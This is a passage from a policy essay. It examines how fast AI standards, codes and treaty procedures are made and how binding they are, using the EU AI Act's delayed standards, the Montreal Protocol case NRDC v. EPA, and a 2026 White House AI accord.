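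The EU makes heavier use of standards. Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, checking and maintaining their products. A European standard, EN 18286, sets out what such a system should contain. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17. They do not have to prove at the outset that their method was good enough, although an authority can still try to show that they broke the law.

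A treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to cite a particular edition of a standard or whichever edition is latest. If they cite the 2026 edition, a revision has no legal effect until the parties update the reference. Citing the latest edition avoids that delay but lets standards bodies change what governments must do without their further agreement. The EU cites a particular edition, and the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal before the presumption of conformity applies.

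### ISO's AI standards and the frontier

Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes his complaint that ISO and IEC took far too long, four to five years, to produce their AI risk management standard. That standard, ISO/IEC 23894, came out in February 2023, four years and ten months after their joint committee on AI first met in April 2018, so five years is about the longest the committee could have spent on it.

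ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for organisations that build or use AI, took somewhat less time to develop. Work on it began around 2020, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023.

The lead among frontier models changes much faster than committees write standards. Epoch AI found that the top model on its capabilities index kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 33 times while a committee spent four and a half years on one standard. The true number would be lower, because a few models, including GPT-4, led for much longer than the median.

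But a management standard does not become outdated when the leader changes. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit itself. A company can do these things whatever kind of model it sells. Meserole's complaint is still fair about the delay, because companies had no such standard in the meantime.

A standard for testing a particular ability is more likely to go out of date. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted what its backers call the first standard of its kind for benchmarking foundation models (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Suppose a standard like this required extra safeguards for any model that answered 60 per cent of 200 published biology questions. That threshold would go out of date like any other benchmark score. Developers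 might also train on the questions, and a high score would then show little about a model's ability in biology.

A better standard would set the method, such as how testers choose questions and how many attempts a model gets, and let someone else replace the questions. ISO already handles country codes this way, outside its ordinary procedure. South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011, and an ISO agency gave it a code about a month later. The agency can be this quick partly because it takes country names from the UN. Choosing questions about dangerous biology would require much more judgement, and the people choosing them would need to keep them secret.

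### The late European standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, so the drafters began without a final law. They also could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

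CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and told Euronews (2025) that month that the work would extend into 2026. The Commission then renewed its request. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the standards committee, gives the new deadline as August 2026, while *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. Most of the standards were late under either deadline.

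In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. They first stopped registering new AI projects unconnected with the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the stronger measures they adopted in October. A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts, then send them to the wider working groups for final comments. A draft that passed its public enquiry vote could be published without a formal vote. Comments made during the enquiry would then be held for the next version.

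The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). They do not seem to have used the shortcut for this standard, since its catalogue entry in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed in June.

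EN 18286 gained legal effect later still. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. That was about 41 months after the original request, and the other standards were still unfinished that month.

### How far standards caused the postponement

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, citing missing standards, guidance and compliance tools, as well as delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that assess products.

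The Commission proposed that the duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Its plan also set final start dates in case the tools never came. Parliament and the Council rejected the link to standards and chose fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as screening job applicants, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

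The regulation's preamble lists late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as causes, but does not rank them. The Commission's original plan suggests it saw standards as central. Even if the standards had been on time, however, some countries would have had no authority ready to enforce the rules.

The missing standards also did not make the delay legally necessary. Companies could have shown in other ways that they met their duties, but at greater cost, which the preamble gives as a reason for the delay. The same regulation also loosened rules that had little to do with standards, such as companies' duty to train staff about AI, so a general wish to reduce costs probably influenced the new dates too.

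The Commission's proposal became a signed regulation in less than eight months and entered into force six days before the original deadline. In this case the EU changed binding law faster than its standards bodies could finish a document on quality management. Legislators also used the regulation to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, citing the spread of such systems since 2024.

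### The code written in nine months

The AI Act also called for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models meet their separate duties. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Roughly 1,000 participants could comment, but independent experts led the drafting and did not need to win a vote among national bodies.

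| Text | Work began | Text finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | 2018 or later | February 2023 | Four to five years, according to Meserole |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | About 2020 | December 2023 | Three to four years |
| EN 18286, quality management | May 2023 (request) | July 2026 | 38 months |
| EU code of practice | September 2024 | July 2025 | Nine months |
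| EU regulation postponing high-risk duties | November 2025 (proposal) | July 2026 | Under eight months |

The code took about a quarter as long to produce as EN 18286, but it has less legal weight. Developers can rely on it to show how they comply, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. They can also refuse to sign it, as Meta did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models, so the code was serving much of the purpose that standards normally would.

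Much of the code deals with processes, so it does not need rewriting for every new model. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The quick drafting left some of this unclear. Fifteen months after the code, the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this one commitment with a checklist for the part it considers most in need of clarification.

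### What the extra time buys

The European standards committee told governments in September 2025 that consensus takes time but is crucial to good standards. Companies are more likely to use a voluntary standard if their engineers helped write it and their objections were answered. Consensus also matters legally, because the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade listed it in 2000 among the principles for developing international standards. A text that a few countries pushed through may therefore have a weaker claim to be an international standard.

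Building consensus was not the only cause of the delay, though, as the committee also reported that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. Agreement among standards bodies also did not make ISO/IEC 42001 suitable for the AI Act. Most of the leading American developers signed the code even though it had no formal consensus procedure. They had a strong reason to sign, because they already faced legal duties and the code offered a recognised way to meet them.

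Consensus may also become harder to reach. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker that this was already happening in a more fragmented world. Chinese companies and institutions are very active in international standards work, and an American or European government might hesitate to write their preferred tests into law.

The European shortcuts also drew criticism. Several key people involved opposed the use of small drafting groups, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent.

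Publishing first and dealing with comments later is a reasonable risk for a management standard, where a bad clause mostly creates useless paperwork. It is more dangerous for a safety test, because a company whose system passed a faulty test could have a legal presumption in its favour until the Commission withdrew the reference or the standards bodies published a correction.

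## Whether faster rule-making weakens binding force

Shipping amendments, ozone adjustments and technical standards can take effect without a new round of ratifications. Step 4 of the pacing objection is that this speed weakens states' obligations. But a rule can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so the claim has to be split into parts before anyone can test it.

### Five parts of binding force

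Binding force has at least five parts:

1. Legal duty: whether a state that breaks the rule breaches international law.
2. Precision: whether an outsider can tell that a state has broken it.
3. Difficulty of escape: how easily a state can refuse the rule or leave it.
4. Consequences: what a state suffers for breaking it.
5. Effect in national courts: whether judges will enforce it against a government or company.

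These parts do not always occur together. Canada had a binding and precise emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, but it was going to miss the target by a wide margin. It gave a year's notice in December 2011 and left the protocol shortly before the target period ended. The G7's Hiroshima code is fairly detailed but creates no legal duty.

The table scores six ways of making or changing rules. Speed means the wait after adoption.

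| Method | Speed | Legal duty | Precision | Difficulty of escape | Consequences | National courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified protocol (Kyoto) | Low: one to seven years | High: each party accepts the text | High: a number for each rich country | Medium: states can stay out or leave | Low: states can leave first | Medium: lawmakers have usually approved the text |
| Tacit acceptance (shipping) | Medium: 16 months or more | High, except for objectors | High: technical limits | Medium: states must object in time | High: foreign ports can detain ships | Medium: some countries need a new law |
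| Binding adjustment (ozone) | High: about eight months | High: binds every party | High: percentages and dates | High: states must leave the treaty | Medium: members can suspend privileges | Medium: US law mentions adjustments, but courts have hardly tested them |
| Opt-out system (whaling) | High: about three months | High, except for objectors | High: catch limits | Low: states need only object | Low: Norway faced no trade sanctions | Medium: depends on national law |
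| Technical body (draft AI treaty) | High: immediate | High, but for 30 days | High: a compute limit | Low: either leading power can refuse an extension | High on paper: inspectors can stop a training run | Low: no legislature has seen the new limit |
| Soft law (G7 code) | High: immediate | None | Varies | Low: companies can ignore it | Low: mostly embarrassment | Low: indirect at most |

These scores are judgements about one example of each method, and nobody has tried the technical body. Shipping and whaling have similar rules on objections, but a ship has to enter foreign ports, while a whaling boat can sell its catch at home.

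Faster rule-making does not always weaken binding force. Ozone adjustments take effect sooner than shipping amendments and are harder for states to escape. Speed hardly reduces precision, and drafters may be more willing to write down a number if they know they can correct it. However, the other fast methods are easier to escape, and national courts are least likely to enforce rules that no legislature has approved.

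### Why governments resist rules they cannot foresee

The risk that later majorities will tighten a rule can keep a government out of a treaty. Suppose a government values an AI treaty with today's compute limit at 10 points. If a later majority tightened the limit so sharply that the government's companies had to cancel major projects, it would lose 30 points instead. Let *q* be the chance of this. The treaty's expected value is then 10(1 − *q*) − 30*q*, or 10 − 40*q*, so the government gains from joining only if *q* is below 25 per cent.

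An opt-out would remove the risk, but the limit might then not bind the countries that matter most. Drafters could instead restrict how far the limit may move. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst permitted change would leave the government only 2 points worse off than if it had not joined. The treaty would then be worth 10 − 12*q*, and joining would make sense up to a *q* of about 83 per cent. A quick procedure may make a bad change more likely, but restricting the size of the change can more than make up for that.

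Governments often ask for a veto as well. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007), the law professor Laurence Helfer gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, where some amendments bind every member once three-fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the votes, approve them. The United States accepted this rule, but it holds about 16 per cent of the votes, so it can block any such amendment alone and can never be bound by one it opposes.

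Helfer calls rule-making nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not ratified or otherwise actively accepted the new duty. Shipping amendments fit this definition because silence is enough to bind a government. Helfer doubts that consenting to the procedure when joining is the same as consenting to the rule, and quotes the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called such advance consent "a pure legal fiction".

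States can usually disobey international rules, even those that legally bind them. Ordinary treaties have what Helfer calls a participation deficit, since the countries that cause a problem may refuse to join. Binding those countries without their approval formally removes this deficit, but it also makes compliance politically harder for them. This can worsen the compliance deficit that international law already has because it lacks a police force.

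### *NRDC v. EPA*

American judges have refused to enforce one kind of quick decision under the Montreal Protocol. In 1997 the protocol's members used an adjustment to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005. The protocol allowed exemptions for uses that the members agreed were critical.

For 2005, the members allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. In their decisions, the members also directed governments to allow new production only where stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their need.

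The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It did not reduce this amount to account for American stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the country's whole allowance for the year. It also let users without an exemption draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

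In August 2006, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, which carries out the protocol in the United States, so federal courts could not enforce them.

The court reasoned that the protocol provides only that members will "decide to permit" critical uses and contains no conditions on them. The judges called this an agreement to agree, which courts do not usually enforce even in an ordinary contract. They also noted that the members had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had not accused the United States of breaking the protocol.

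The court also worried that treating the decisions as law would raise a constitutional problem. It would mean that Congress had either handed law-making to an international body or let others amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. Judge Randolph imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, he wrote, nobody would think they had changed American law.

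The ruling did not settle whether courts can enforce adjustments, since NRDC and the EPA agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. Adjustments have a stronger claim to enforcement than those decisions, because Congress defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". But the Senate does not vote on later adjustments either, so someone could raise the same constitutional objection to them. The court read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether that objection would succeed, and Judge Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the holding was "precise and limited".

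The case also did not decide whether the United States owed other countries a duty to follow the decisions. A government can owe other states a duty that its own courts will not enforce. The court described the decisions as political commitments, to be enforced by negotiation. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post published a week later, questioned whether they were only that.

A quick international vote under an AI treaty may not change what an American company has to do. Congress could reduce this problem by passing a law that tells a regulator to apply limits adopted later under the treaty. It could also restrict the effect of those limits in advance. After the 1997 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol, Congress told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide no more strictly than the protocol required on 21 October 1998. A stricter international schedule adopted after that date would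 not have changed the EPA's instructions.

### When flexibility lets states promise more

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, argues that flexibility can help states make commitments they would otherwise refuse. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she modelled states that want to cooperate but do not know who will gain most. A permanent agreement could leave one of them with a bad bargain. A limited-term agreement that they can later renegotiate lets them start cooperating and learn how it works out.

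Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently under an untested treaty. The compromise was a 25-year term, after which the members would decide whether to extend the treaty. In 1995, the members made it permanent.

This shows that a right to withdraw can bring states into a demanding treaty. It is weaker evidence for fast rule-making, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were protecting themselves against duties they had already accepted, rather than giving a majority the power to impose stricter ones.

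Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested a similar idea statistically in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008). The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members charge extra duties on imports that foreign companies sell unfairly cheaply. In practice, a country needs its own laws and investigators to use this exception. Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with such a system were more likely to join the WTO, promised tighter ceilings on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs. They tried to account for the possibility that countries already keen on trade were more likely to set up these systems.

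On this evidence, a limited escape clause can accompany a deeper commitment. A WTO member that abuses the clause may lose a case before a panel, and the harm from a few years of extra duties is usually reversible. But a country that opts out of a compute limit for a few months might build the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

Helfer also argues that binding states without their consent need not reduce compliance. He thinks that in some fields, including parts of counter-terrorism and environmental protection, the problem and the institutions around it give each state good reason to comply whatever the others do. Outvoting a reluctant state in these fields increases participation without making that state more likely to cheat, though in other fields the temptation to cheat remains.

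A common format for AI incident reports might be one of the easier cases, since a country would gain little by inventing its own. A cap on training compute would probably be harder. If one of the two rival AI powers in the earlier example were outvoted, it would still have the same reason to escape the lower limit, so the treaty would also need monitoring and penalties.

### Treaties that ask little

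Checking whether states obey rules made by fast procedures may not settle the argument, because a high rate of compliance may only mean that the rules were easy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about compliance in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, against scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars concluded that breaches usually come from unclear texts or a lack of capacity, and that help works better than punishment.

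Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by counting their wrong notes. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it switches to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, was shallow because it required cuts in launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. A compute cap set above anything developers planned to use would also be shallow, even though compliance would be perfect.

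Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs for a while. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

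When governments agreed to cooperate much more closely on trade through the WTO in the early 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement by removing each country's power to block a ruling against it. An AI treaty that let its members lower a compute cap every year would also need stronger enforcement over time, because monitoring and penalties that deterred cheating on the first cap might be too weak to deter it on the fourth.

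Their argument also casts doubt on the best counterexample to step 4. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, governments may have accepted binding adjustments because they required little change. But that research is about the original protocol, not the later adjustments that banned CFCs. It is hard to know how much CFC use would have fallen without regulation, since manufacturers were developing substitutes partly because they expected it.

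Depth also poses a problem for defenders of slow treaties. The hypothetical compute cap was fully binding when it took effect, but it was already too high to stop the model its drafters feared. A treaty can remain fully binding after it stops serving the purpose states signed it for. A rule with somewhat less legal force that members kept up to date could prevent more harm.

### The White House accord

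Soft law avoids the trade-off by giving up the legal duty altogether. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of protection:

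1. Controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies agreed on dates quickly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a meeting on 3 December at which the companies committed to hiring their auditors by the end of the month and having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The first deadline is about three months after the signing, whereas the G7 took 15 months to open a reporting framework for its Hiroshima code.

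The accord is weak on most parts of binding force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its precision is mixed. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different tests. Some of the new dates are also soft, since the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the end of January.

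Companies can also easily avoid or leave such commitments. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and a company that signed could withdraw without breaking any law.

The accord might still have some effect in court. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by an AI system might then argue that its developer was negligent because it had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. That change in expectations could take years, and a court might reject the argument.

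It is too early to know whether the companies will keep these promises, but an earlier set offers some evidence. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on how well they had kept them. The companies averaged just over half of the available points overall, and only 17 per cent for protecting models from theft. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but rivals get little reassurance from promises that outsiders cannot check.

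The accord's main weakness as a substitute for a treaty is that it involves only one government and six American companies, so it imposes no duty on China and gives it no right to inspect anything. If the US government wanted to be sure that Chinese developers accepted similar limits, it would still have to negotiate with China.

The accord could still prepare the way for binding rules, as the IAEA's guidelines did for the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The first audits could show which tests work and what they cost. But the audits could also give governments an excuse to postpone legislation, particularly if each company chooses an undemanding auditor and every report is favourable.

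### Open-ended powers and agreed directions

Step 4 is most convincing when a treaty gives an international body open-ended power. If the body could impose any measure it thought necessary for AI safety, no government could estimate what it would give up by joining. Powerful countries would insist on a veto or an exit, and American courts might not enforce the body's decisions. The 30-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes such a check, because either the United States or China can refuse to extend a new limit.

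The claim is much weaker when states agree in advance which number may change, in which direction and by how much. For example, a treaty could require governments to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Each January, a technical body would estimate how much less compute developers needed for the same ability. The threshold would fall by that proportion, but never by more than half in one year, so after three years it could be no lower than 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

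A parliament could work out this worst case before voting. Parliament would have approved the formula, so a court would have less reason to think that foreigners were making national law. The new threshold could apply within weeks and bind every member, with no opt-out.

Before they sign, governments must agree whether the formula should raise or lower the number. As with the EU's threshold, the right direction may be unclear, and settling it could add a year or more to the negotiations.

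A formula also adjusts too slowly after an unexpected advance. If another invention saved as much compute as the transformer may have, a threshold that could fall by at most half each year would take almost three years to catch up. Members could add an emergency power, but they would probably want it subject to the same vetoes and time limits as in Scher and colleagues' draft. Fast rule-making is therefore most likely to weaken the obligation when AI progress is least predictable.

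Applying the formula to a cap instead of a reporting threshold would give governments more reason to cheat or leave, even if AI progressed smoothly. This temptation comes from how much the cap demands, so an equally strict cap that every parliament had spent years ratifying would also create it.
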